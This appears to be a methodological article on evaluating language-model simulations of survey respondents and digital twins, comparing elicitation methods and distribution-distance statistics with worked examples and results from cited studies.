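In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on Meister and colleagues' three datasets. They measured entropy on a scale from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. Average entropy was 0.75 for the human answers, 0.32 for the token probabilities and 0.85 for the verbalised distributions. The verbalised distributions were therefore much closer to the human spread, but too even.

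This excess evenness can make a model appear to represent people it knows little about. When OLMo-3.1-32B was not told whom to simulate, its verbalised distributions matched Mongolia better than all but one of 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolian respondents' answers being spread nearly evenly across the options.

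They also found that the percentages a model writes can be a poor guide to its choices. When three of the models answered World Values Survey questions as people from a given country, the option with the highest written percentage differed from the one with the highest token probability on 37% of questions. Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions. It raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6% across the three datasets, but the total variation distance from human answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. The average may be a useful estimate, but the model neither writes it nor samples from it.

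### One answer per persona, and several models together

In simulated surveys, each persona usually gives one answer, so the spread of answers comes from both random draws and differences between the persona descriptions. But people with the same profile often disagree, and a model that gives each persona the most likely answer loses that disagreement. If 70% of the people with one profile would vote for a candidate, a model that instead writes "70% and 30%" for each of their personas will get the average right.

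Ahnert and colleagues tested this choice with 32 million simulated answers from ten models to questions from four American and German political surveys. They compared eight ways of obtaining an answer from each persona. Verbalised distributions, averaged over the personas, consistently came closest to the distributions in human groups, but forcing the model to write a single valid option best predicted individual answers on three of the four surveys.

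Pooling the answers of several models also adds variety. If one model always answers 2 on a five-point scale and another always answers 4, the pooled answers have a standard deviation of 1, even though neither model varies. That spread depends on which models the researcher chose. A third model that always answers 4 would change the split from 50–50 to 33–67 without adding any information about people.

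Pooling can't supply answers that all the models omit, either. In one of Huang and colleagues' games, a player decides how to divide $100 with a stranger. All nine proprietary models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were the same distance (25.8) from the human choices. This suggests that all nine always proposed the same division, in which case their pooled answers would have no spread.

### Turning free text into ratings

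Models often choose the middle of a rating scale when they have to answer with a number. Researchers can instead let them answer in words and convert the text to a rating, for example by having a second model, or a new instance of the same one, rate each answer.

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, developed an alternative at the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive. Their method, semantic similarity rating, has four steps:

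1. The model receives a demographic profile and a product concept, and writes a short reply about how likely it is to buy the product.
2. An embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, processes the reply and five reference statements. Each statement stands for one rating, from "very unlikely" to "very likely" to buy.
3. Software calculates the cosine similarity between the reply and each statement, a measure of how closely their lists of numbers point in the same direction.
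4. It subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them, then divides by the total so that the results sum to one.

If s_r is the similarity to the statement for rating r, the probability of that rating is

p(r) = (s_r − s_min) / Σ (s_k − s_min)

where the sum runs over all five ratings. For example, similarities of 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.48 and 0.46 become probabilities of 0%, 8%, 21%, 38% and 33%. The subtraction is necessary because even opposite statements about buying a product have similar embeddings, and the probabilities would otherwise be almost equal. The researchers averaged the results over six sets of reference statements, then over all the simulated consumers.

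They tested the method on 57 surveys of personal care products with 9,300 human participants. The table shows GPT-4o's results. The first score is one minus the largest gap between the cumulative human and model distributions, so 1 is a perfect match. The second is the correlation between human and simulated average ratings across products, divided by the correlation between two halves of the human sample.

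| Source of the rating | Similarity of distributions | Share of attainable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Number chosen directly | 0.26 | 82% |
| Free text, rated by a judge model | 0.72 | 85% |
| Free text, rated by semantic similarity | 0.88 | 90% |

When GPT-4o chose a number directly, it usually picked 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. Semantic similarity removed most of that error, but some of the spread it produces comes from the conversion itself. If every simulated consumer wrote the reply in the example above, the panel's ratings would still have a standard deviation of 0.93. A wide spread could therefore mean that consumers disagree or that individual replies are ambiguous. The method has an optional setting that widens or narrows the distribution, much as temperature does, but Maier and colleagues left it at its neutral value.

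Another of their experiments shows why a close match to the human distribution can mislead. When they removed the demographic profiles from Gemini-2.0-flash's prompts, the similarity between simulated and human distributions rose from 0.82 to 0.91 with the best set of reference statements, but the share of attainable correlation fell from 92% to 50%. The simulated consumers now matched the usual human pattern of 4s and 5s but responded much less to the product. Human averages barely differed between products, so nearly the same distribution could fit every survey. Maier and colleagues wrote their reference statements to work well on these 57 surveys, and acknowledge that they might do worse elsewhere.

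*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) independently tested the conversion step. Reference statements in everyday language beat formal survey wording by 29 percentage points. On 69 texts with an expected rating, semantic similarity gave exactly that rating about two-thirds of the time, compared with 87% for Claude and 83% for GPT-4o as judges. The Claude judge's errors had about a quarter of the variance of those from semantic similarity. Vera Pichardo treats this as a sign that judges compress variation, but a more accurate judge would also make smaller errors. Checking a sample of texts against human ratings would help distinguish these explanations.

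### Settings that create or hide spread

The order and labels of the options can determine a model's answers. Suppose a model always picks the option labeled "A". If "yes" is labeled "A" in every prompt, all of the model's answers will be "yes". If the researcher swaps the options in half of the prompts, the answers will split evenly between "yes" and "no". Neither result reflects an opinion, although the even split looks the same as real disagreement.

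*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found that this happens in practice. The researchers gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey, on subjects such as sex, employment and health insurance, and read the token probabilities. Every model was biased towards or against the label "A". After the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were close to uniform on almost every question, even those that nearly all Americans answer the same way. As a result, models seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly divided. Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still more even than those of any human population in the comparison.

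The order of options still matters in newer models. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options and switched between letters and full text, then measured how often simulated people kept the same answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the model had to write out one valid option. Gu and colleagues asked models to choose at random from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the models favoured "up". When "up" moved to the front of the list, they favoured "left" and "right". Researchers should therefore randomise the order of options, but also check the spread within each order, because randomisation makes a model's preference for a position look like disagreement between simulated people.

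Raising the temperature also adds spread, but not specifically on the questions where people disagree. A temperature of 2, the highest that major providers usually allow, changes a 99–1 split to 91–9 whether the public is divided or almost unanimous. When Meister and colleagues chose the temperature that best fitted the human answers, GPT-4's token-probability score improved from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama 3 70B's improved only from 0.495 to 0.469. Without human answers to fit, a researcher wouldn't know which temperature to choose. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10, but the models' draws still failed the tests, and more responses became unusable as the temperature rose.

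Refusals and hedged answers need their own categories. If a model refuses 60 times in 100 runs, says yes 36 times and says no 4 times, leaving out the refusals turns 36% support into 90%. A model that replies "It depends on the details" every time has taken no position. If a judge gives each reply a middle rating of 3, the results will look like a moderate consensus. Scoring by semantic similarity may instead divide each reply among several ratings, which would look like disagreement.

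### Choosing a method for the question

To find out what a model knows about a population, researchers should ask it for a verbalised distribution, meaning the percentage of people it thinks would give each answer. This separates the model's knowledge from its difficulty with random draws. Researchers should still check whether the percentages are too even, especially on questions where most people agree.

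To see how a model behaves towards users, researchers need to send it the kinds of prompts that users send, each in a separate conversation and at the product's temperature setting, then classify the replies and count the refusals. The percentages a model gives when asked to estimate a distribution don't show this behaviour. Token probabilities are a useful shortcut only if the product's answer is a single token, such as a rating or a yes-or-no decision.

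Evaluating a simulated sample requires testing the whole procedure that produced it, including the personas, the choice of models and the conversion of text into ratings. If the sample is too narrow but the model's percentages are accurate, Meister and colleagues suggest drawing answers from those percentages with ordinary software. This can correct the distribution for one question, but if the software draws answers to each question separately, a simulated person's views on taxes and immigration will be unrelated even where real people's views are correlated.

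## Statistics for comparing two distributions

Some statistics compare only how spread out human and model answers are. Others measure the distance between the two distributions, so they also capture cases where the model's answers are varied but distributed differently from people's. In the formulas below, p_i is the share of people who choose option i, and q_i is the share of the model's answers that are option i.

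### Comparing the amount of spread

The SD ratio compares standard deviations (σ):

SD ratio = σ_model / σ_human

An SD ratio of 0.5 means that the model's answers typically lie half as far from their mean as human answers do. Because the ratio doesn't depend on where the mean is, researchers also need to report the error in the mean. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), a study of simulated consumers, measures this error with Glass's Δ, which is the model's mean minus the human mean, divided by the human standard deviation. Adding empirical evidence to the prompts moved the model's mean closer to the human mean in all four setups, but the SD ratio stayed below 1 in every test. In one setup, it rose only from 0.335 to 0.400.

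Summaries across many items can hide errors in the SD ratio. If the ratio is 0.5 on one item and 1.5 on another, the average is 1, the same as if the model matched the human spread on both. Leaving out items on which the model always gives the same answer, where the ratio is zero, also makes the result look better. Ahn and colleagues report a median ratio of 0.49 for one collection of experiments, but they exclude 28 outcomes on which the model gave every simulated person the same answer, and list them separately.

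Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, average variances instead of ratios. They first divide each variance by the square of the scale's range, so that a ten-point question doesn't count for more than a four-point one. Too much spread on some questions can still offset too little on others.

For options with no natural order, such as brands, researchers can use the entropy difference:

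ΔH = −Σ q_i log₂ q_i + Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The entropy difference is the model's entropy minus the human entropy, so a negative value means that the model's answers are spread less evenly across the options than people's are. Entropy does not depend on which option receives which share. If parties A, B and C receive 70%, 20% and 10% of human answers but 10%, 20% and 70% of the model's, the entropy difference is zero even though the shares of the largest and smallest parties are swapped.

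### Measuring the distance between distributions

Total variation distance adds up the gaps between the shares and halves the result:

TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

The halving is needed because every percentage point missing from one option appears as an extra point on another. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the model gives only answers that no human gave. Grief-Albert and colleagues describe it equivalently as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

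Jensen–Shannon divergence builds on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is based on the ratio between the two shares for each option:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

KL divergence is infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people gave. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, m = ½(p + q):

JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

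With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence also ranges from 0 to 1. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, and the abbreviation JSD can mean either. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses JSD to mean the distance and calculates it with natural logarithms, while *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the distance with base-2 logarithms. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state which quantity and which logarithm they used.

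Total variation and Jensen–Shannon treat every option as a separate category, so mistaking "strongly agree" for "agree" costs as much as mistaking it for "strongly disagree". Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer has to move. On a scale from 1 to K,

W = Σ |F_p(k) − F_q(k)|, for k from 1 to K − 1

where F_p(k) and F_q(k) are the shares of human and model answers at or below k. Dividing by K − 1 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

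*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wasserstein distance because it accounts for how far apart answers are on the scale. On one ten-point question about religion, 37% of middle-aged American men chose 10, while the model put 90% of its probability on 5. Total variation would capture the mismatch between the two distributions, but not the five-point gap between the model's main answer and the most common human answer.

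### A worked example on a five-point scale

In this invented example, human answers are spread across a five-point scale, with somewhat more at the ends. Model A nearly always answers 3. Model B answers only 1, 3 or 5.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 25% | 0% | 28.75% |
| Answer 2 | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Answer 3 | 20% | 80% | 42.5% |
| Answer 4 | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Answer 5 | 25% | 0% | 28.75% |
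| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Variance | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| SD ratio | – | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Entropy difference, in bits | – | −1.36 | −0.73 |
| Total variation distance | – | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, base 2 | – | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Wasserstein distance | – | 1.10 | 0.30 |

Model A's Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between its cumulative shares and people's, counted from the bottom of the scale. The cumulative shares up to 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 25%, 40%, 60% and 75% for people and 0%, 10%, 90% and 100% for the model. The gaps are 0.25, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25, so the distance is 1.10. Turning one distribution into the other therefore means moving answers by 1.1 points on average.

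An SD ratio of 1 does not show that two distributions match. Model B has the same mean and variance as the human answers, so its SD ratio is exactly 1, but it never gives the answers that 30% of people chose. Its total variation and Wasserstein distances from the human distribution are both 0.30.

In this example, the Jensen–Shannon score also depends on the formula used. Model A's divergence is 0.40 with base-2 logarithms and 0.27 with natural logarithms. Its distance is 0.63 with base-2 logarithms and 0.52 with natural logarithms. A reader comparing scores from two papers that use different formulas could wrongly conclude that one model is better.

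### Separating location, spread and shape

One version of the Wasserstein distance, called W₂, squares the distance that each answer moves, averages the squares and takes the square root. Its square splits exactly into three parts, as *Basic statistics for probabilistic symbolic variables* (2011) proves:

W₂² = (μ_p − μ_q)² + (σ_p − σ_q)² + 2σ_pσ_q(1 − ρ)

The formula's terms measure differences in location, spread and shape. Here ρ is the correlation between the human answers and the model's answers when each set is sorted from lowest to highest and the two are paired by rank. ρ equals 1 when the distributions differ only in their mean and standard deviation. *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation* (2026) uses the formula to show which kind of error a model makes.

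For Model A, W₂² is 1.70, of which 1.14 comes from spread and 0.56 from shape. For Model B, W₂² is 0.30, all from shape. Stretching a model's answers away from their mean can correct a difference in spread, so it would help Model A, but it can't make Model B answer 2 or 4.

Ahn and colleagues found real distributions with both problems. In three of their four datasets, shape accounted for a median of 29% to 33% of the squared distance. The fourth dataset contains GPT-3's answers to four questions from a US election survey. Its median SD ratio was 0.99, but shape accounted for 59.5% of the squared distance. Four questions are too few to say much about GPT-3, but they show that distributions in real data can have a near-perfect SD ratio and still match poorly.

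They also tested whether narrowing alone could explain the differences in shape. Using the largest set of suitable items from any untuned model, they rescaled the human answers to each item to match the model's mean and standard deviation, then rounded them to the original scale. The skewness (lopsidedness) of these rescaled answers still correlated at 0.75 with that of the original human answers. The correlation was only 0.40 for the model's own answers, so the model had distorted the shape as well as reducing the spread.

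### Yes/no, unordered, ordered and count data

The type of answer determines which statistics make sense:

| Type of answer | Distance | Measure of spread | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Difference in the share saying yes | None needed | Averages over items can hide collapse |
| Unordered options, such as brands | Total variation or Jensen–Shannon | Entropy difference | All wrong options count as equally far away |
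| Ordered options, such as agreement | Wasserstein | SD ratio | Both usually assume equal steps between options |
| Counts and amounts | Wasserstein | SD ratio | A few extreme answers can dominate |

A yes/no item needs no separate measure of spread because the share answering yes fixes the variance. If that share is p, and yes and no are scored 1 and 0, the variance is p(1 − p). Suppose 70% of people answer yes but only 30% of a model's answers are yes. Both variances are 0.21, so the SD ratio is 1 even though the model has reversed the majority. The difference in shares, 0.4, shows this error and equals both the total variation distance and the Wasserstein distance.

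The same formula explains why pooling hid the collapse in the ten-dilemma example. The pooled variance depends only on the overall share of yes answers, and it was 0.25 for both people and the model. Researchers can detect collapse by averaging the absolute gap for each item, or by counting the items on which people are divided but the model is unanimous.

Wasserstein distance is unsuitable for unordered options because it depends on the order in which a researcher lists them. Moving 10% of answers from the first political party on a list to the third counts twice as much as moving them to the second. The distance works well for counts and prices, because it gives the error in units such as packs or dollars and doesn't require grouping the numbers into bins. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) uses it for prices, bids and order quantities, where an error of one unit should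 count less than an error of ten. But extreme answers have a large effect in small samples. If one of 52 shoppers plans to buy 30 packs and the corresponding simulated shopper plans to buy 4, that pair alone can add 0.5 packs to the distance.

Surveys often mix several types of question. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) uses normalised Wasserstein distance for ordered questions in the World Values Survey and total variation for unordered ones. Wu and colleagues found that 59% of GlobalOpinionQA questions had ordered options and then took a similar approach, but with Jensen–Shannon distance for the unordered questions. An average that combines different distances depends on the mix of questions, because the distances have different scales.

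The choice of distance can change which method appears better. Wu and colleagues compared direct prompting with Modular Pluralism, which averages answers from models trained on text from different communities. With Mistral-7B, direct prompting was slightly closer to the human answers by Jensen–Shannon distance (0.322 against 0.329) but slightly further by normalised Wasserstein distance (0.254 against 0.249).

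### When a minority answer disappears

A small distance can hide the complete loss of a minority answer. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people divide 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, while a model divides 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. A second model that divides 60%, 30% and 10% has the same total variation distance but keeps every answer:

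| | Model drops the minority answer | Model keeps every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model's shares | 70%, 30%, 0% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, base 2 | 0.057 | 0.010 |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| KL divergence from human to model shares | Infinite | 0.04 |

Chi-square divergence squares each gap and divides it by a reference share, here the human one: Σ (q_i − p_i)² / p_i. An error on a rare answer therefore adds more to the total than an equally large error on a common one. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports it alongside Jensen–Shannon divergence. All three divergences in the table distinguish the models, but their totals don't show which answer is missing. KL divergence is also too strict when a model is sampled only a few times, because it is infinite even if a rare answer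 is missing only by chance.

Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting missing and rare answers separately from the overall distance. Wu and colleagues developed measures for this purpose in their work on "majority-default collapse", in which a model concentrates on one option although people also choose others in substantial numbers. They call a question divided if no answer has more than 60% of the human responses in a given country, which is true of 57% of the question–country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA. They then calculate two scores:

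- TailJSD removes the most common human answer from both distributions, rescales the remaining shares to sum to one, and takes the Jensen–Shannon distance between them.
- Top-2 mass is the share of the model's answers that fall on the two most common human answers.

They used these scores to test their method, in which a model predicts answers from several perspectives within each demographic group and then averages them. On divided questions, it reduced TailJSD from 0.27 under direct prompting to 0.24 and raised Top-2 mass from 0.55 to 0.58. The method also did better than direct prompting with the cutoff at 55% or 65% instead of 60%.

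TailJSD and top-2 mass can miss collapse. Suppose people's answers split 50%, 30% and 20%, and a model's split 98%, 1.2% and 0.8%. After the top answer is removed, both distributions become 60–40, so TailJSD is zero, a perfect score. The model's top-2 mass is 99.2%, and Wu and colleagues treat higher values as better, although the human figure is only 80%. Comparing the model's share for the top answer with the human share (98% against 50%) reveals the collapse.

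*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures this concentration directly. It tested 20 OpinionQA questions with five personas each, running every combination 50 times. In 57 of the 100 combinations the model gave the same answer every time, and in 80 its top answer appeared in more than 90% of runs. Answers usually varied little within a persona, but they could still differ between personas, so these figures don't measure the spread of the whole simulated sample.

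*The One-Word Census* (2026) applies the same idea to 105 models. Their most common answer was about twice as dominant as the most common human answer. The study also measures the share of answers in the tail, which would show whether the models still give less common answers.

### What counts as a good score

A distance between two distributions is easier to interpret next to the distances that simple alternatives would produce. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) uses total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, to compare the labels that people and a group of models gave to debate texts. With detailed labels, the distance was 0.49 between the models and people, 0.45 between two halves of the human labellers, and 0.75 when the model labels were randomised. The models therefore differed from people only slightly more than the two human halves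 differed from each other. With broader labels, the distance between the models and people fell to 0.32, but the distance between the human halves fell further, to 0.19, so the gap between the two distances grew.

The best possible score also depends on how many answers the model gives. Wedgwood and colleagues collected one response for each combination of model, prompt, country and question. A single response can't match the spread of answers in a divided population. In the five-point example, the best single answer is 3, which has a Wasserstein distance of 1.30 from the human distribution.

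Moon and colleagues used baselines for three types of answer in their study of instant noodle purchases. The 12 conditions combined three brands with four kinds of promotion: a coupon, a quantity discount, a free gift and a prize draw. For each condition, people said whether they would buy any noodles (yes/no data), which brand they would choose (unordered data) and how many packs they would buy (count data). The survey was never published, so the models are unlikely to have seen its results in training.

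The models answered as each of the 52 people, five times per condition, for a total of 3,120 runs per model and prompt format. The researchers compared the results with the pooled and exact-mean predictors and with an even split among all the possible options. For brands, which have no mean, they replaced the exact-mean predictor with one that gives everyone the most popular brand. Lower scores are better:

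| | Buys any noodles (JSD) | Brand (JSD) | Number of packs (Wasserstein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.003 | 0.014 | 1.467 |
| Pooled human distribution | 0.001 | 0.074 | 0.641 |
| Everyone at the mean or top brand | 0.000 | 0.216 | 2.665 |
| Even split | 0.209 | 0.109 | 4.623 |

A model can get a perfect score on the yes/no question just by matching the share of people who buy. On brand choice, a baseline that predicts the most popular brand for everyone scores worse than an even split across brands, because it leaves out the other brands' customers. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, beat every baseline on this question, so it responded to the promotions while keeping much of the variety in people's choices.

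For the number of packs, the error from putting everyone at the mean is the average distance of human answers from that mean. The pooled distribution did best because it keeps the variety of human answers, but it also had the advantage of including the same people's answers to the condition under test. The even split did worst because it gave too much weight to large purchases.

JSD can also be low because most people gave the same answer. Four models said that every shopper would buy noodles under every promotion, yet their JSD was only 0.025. Their average error of 4.8 percentage points implies that people said yes about 95% of the time, so even answers with no variation were close to the human distribution.

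The models also ranked differently by error in the mean than by Wasserstein distance. Qwen3-VL-8B had the smallest error in the mean number of packs, 0.73, with a Wasserstein distance of 1.81. Gemini-2.5-Pro had a larger error in the mean, 1.43, but a smaller Wasserstein distance, 1.47. However, the published figures contain an unexplained inconsistency. Llama-3.2-11B has an error in the mean of 2.10 and a Wasserstein distance of only 1.67, but a Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than the difference in means if both come from the same answers. Comparisons between the two columns are therefore only approximate.

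Moon and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning helped. In some runs, the model first wrote background assumptions about the shopper, either freely or in a set structure, and the researchers added this text to the prompts for all 12 conditions. Average JSD rose from 0.264 without reasoning to 0.286 with free reasoning and 0.290 with structured reasoning, and the models also tracked differences between conditions less well. Presenting the same persona as structured data instead of prose had a larger effect, lowering JSD from 0.283 to 0.237.

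The researchers suggest that reasoning commits a model to one justification and so narrows its answers. This is plausible, but JSD would also rise if reasoning moved the answers away from the human ones without narrowing them. Comparing the entropy of brand choices and the SD ratio for packs, with and without reasoning, would distinguish the two explanations.

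## Whether the right people hold the right answers

The distances between distributions don't change if simulated people swap answers, so they can't show whether a digital twin, a model answering as a particular real person, gives that person's answers.

### Digital twins and the average answer

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, surveyed 2,058 US adults in four waves. Participants spent almost two and a half hours answering 500 questions on topics including demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The fourth wave repeated 88 of the questions, which came from a pricing study and experiments on judgement. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini each person's other answers and had it predict the answers to those 88.

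Each prediction's accuracy was one minus its distance from the real answer, as a share of the scale. The twins' accuracy was 71.7%. When people answered the same questions again, their second answers scored 81.7% against their first. The twins were therefore about 88% as accurate as the people themselves, but even random guesses scored 59.2%.

Ahn and colleagues reconstructed this test and added a baseline that predicts the average of other people's answers for each person. The baseline used no information about the person but reached 92.6% of the human retest accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the twins, which used hours of each person's answers. They also cite *Synthetic Personalities*, which found that a model with no persona gets many answers right because many questions have a common answer that the model can predict.

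The twins' answers also varied too little on some questions. About 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine with a 5% risk of death that protected against a flu with a 10% risk, but only 4% of twins did. People were split between two lotteries, while every twin chose the safer one.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same panel to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. They compared twins built from full records with simpler alternatives, using GPT-4.1:

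| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record did not significantly change accuracy compared with demographics alone, but it raised the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. If their twins both answer 3, each is off by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but they rank the two people correctly.

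The correlation has to be calculated across people, separately for each question. A correlation across questions can be high even if the model gives every person the same answer to a given question, because it rises when the model correctly predicts which questions get high ratings.

### Splitting an answer into signal and noise

An average correlation of 0.2 is low, but part of the reason could be that people's answers are unstable. If someone would give a different answer next month, no model can be expected to predict today's answer exactly. Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions in the twin dataset to measure this instability. They divide an answer into four parts:

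answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

Suppose the average answer to a question about public transport is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Maria answers 78. Her deviation from the item mean is 18 points. She might answer 4 points above average on most questions (the person signal), and rate public transport 9 points higher than that tendency implies (the person-by-item signal). The remaining 5 points are noise, perhaps from her mood or a hasty reading. If she answers again a month later, the 60, 4 and 9 stay the same, but the noise might be −3, giving an answer of 70.

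One answer can't reveal these parts, but two answers from each of many people can. The noise on one occasion is assumed to be unrelated to the noise on the other, so only stable signal makes people's two deviations rise and fall together. The covariance between the two sets of deviations therefore estimates the variance of the signal:

stable share = Cov(first deviation, second deviation) / Var(deviation)

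When the variance is the same on both occasions, this is also the correlation between them. The researchers needed answers to many questions to separate the two kinds of signal, because a person's general tendency affects all their answers, while the person-by-item signal differs from one question to the next. They used a statistical model to estimate the sizes of all the parts at once.

Across 49 questions with ordered answers, 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise. Of the stable 61.2%, 54.8 percentage points came from differences in how people responded to particular questions (the person-by-item signal), and only 6.4 came from differences in whether they tended to answer high or low (the person signal).

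These shares depend on the questions and on the time between answers, which was typically about four weeks. Real changes of mind in that time count as noise, and answers people repeat from memory count as signal. For questions about people's own support for policies, 74.6% of the variance was stable.

### How much of the signal models recover

Ahn and colleagues then tested predictions from four datasets. Two came from the twin studies. The others were GPT-3's answers to four questions from the 2016 US election survey, and a model's predictions for social science experiments. That model, based on Qwen2.5-14B, had been trained on 170 studies and was tested on 40 others. The researchers subtracted the human item mean from both the predictions and the real answers, then calculated how much of the variance in people's deviations the predictions could explain:

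| Dataset | Median SD ratio | Variance in deviations explained | Model accuracy | Item-mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twins in new studies | 0.63 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twins on repeated questions | 0.58 | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Social science experiments | 0.49 | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| US election survey | 0.99 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |

The accuracy scores use different definitions, so they are comparable only within a row. In every row, the item mean did better than the model. On the election survey, GPT-3's SD ratio was almost perfect, but it explained only about a tenth of the variance in deviations. Most of that came from party identification and ideology, where it explained 19% and 21%, compared with 0.05% for patriotism.

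The models did recover some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the twins' predictions to other participants in the same study, the explained variance fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04% across 10,000 reassignments.

Noise does not explain most of what the models missed. On the repeated questions, the twins explained 5.3% of the variance, though 61.2% of it was stable. They recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which were also noisy, recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal.

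### What SD ratio to expect

The right SD ratio depends on whether each prediction is a best guess or a simulated answer, so a low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost the variety in human answers. The calculation below uses Ahn and colleagues' figures to show the difference.

Suppose a model predicts the stable part of every person's deviation exactly. Its best guesses leave out the unpredictable noise, so they have only 61.2% of the variance of human answers. Their SD ratio is the square root of 0.612, or 0.78, so even a perfect set of best guesses would look too narrow.

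If a model has less information, its best guesses should be narrower still. By the law of total variance, the variance of people's deviations equals the variance of the optimal guesses plus the variance that remains around those guesses. If R² is the share of variance that the guesses explain, then

SD ratio of optimal guesses = √R²

The ratio is 0.22 for a model that can explain 5% of the variance. A model that has no information about individuals should predict the item mean for everyone, which gives a ratio of zero.

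A simulated answer needs to include the unpredictable part as well. The model should draw at random from the answers that a person with those records might give. Across people, the draws have an SD ratio of 1, but each draw adds noise that has nothing to do with the real person's noise. The correlation between draws and real answers is then R², so the draws explain only R² squared of the variance:

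| Information available to the model | SD ratio of best guesses | Variance they explain | SD ratio of random draws | Variance they explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Enough to explain 5% | 0.22 | 5% | 1 | 0.25% |
| All the stable signal | 0.78 | 61% | 1 | 37% |

An SD ratio of 1 is therefore the right target for a simulated sample but not for a set of best guesses. With 5.3% of the variance explained on the repeated questions, optimal best guesses would have a ratio of about 0.23. The twins' ratio was 0.58, so their answers were too narrowly spread for a simulated sample and too widely spread to be the best predictions of individuals. Moving each prediction about 60% of the way towards the item mean would have reduced the squared error but made the answers look even less human. This comparison is rough because 0.58 is a median across questions,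 while 5.3% comes from all the answers pooled.

The expected ratio also depends on the questions. For people's own policy views, where 74.6% of the variance was stable, the best possible guesses would have a ratio of 0.86.

### Fine-tuning can add spread that is mostly noise

Fine-tuning a model on human answers can widen its distribution, and both twin studies released a fine-tuned model. Ahn and colleagues compared each with its original version. Recovered signal is in percentage points of the variance in people's deviations, and the error in item means is in points on a 100-point scale:

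| | New studies, original | New studies, fine-tuned | Repeated questions, original | Repeated questions, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median SD ratio | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Person-by-item signal recovered | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Average error in item means | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

In the new studies, fine-tuning almost restored the human spread, but the recovered person-by-item signal fell by 60%. An evaluation that reported only the SD ratio would have shown a large improvement.

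If fine-tuning had only added random noise to the original predictions, the recovered signal would have fallen in proportion to the increase in variance, to 4.31 × (0.63/0.93)² = 1.98 points. The actual figure was slightly lower, at 1.71, which suggests that the added spread behaved much like noise. On the repeated questions, the same calculation gives 3.68 points, but the actual figure was 0.52, so the fine-tuned model must also have lost information that the original model had used.

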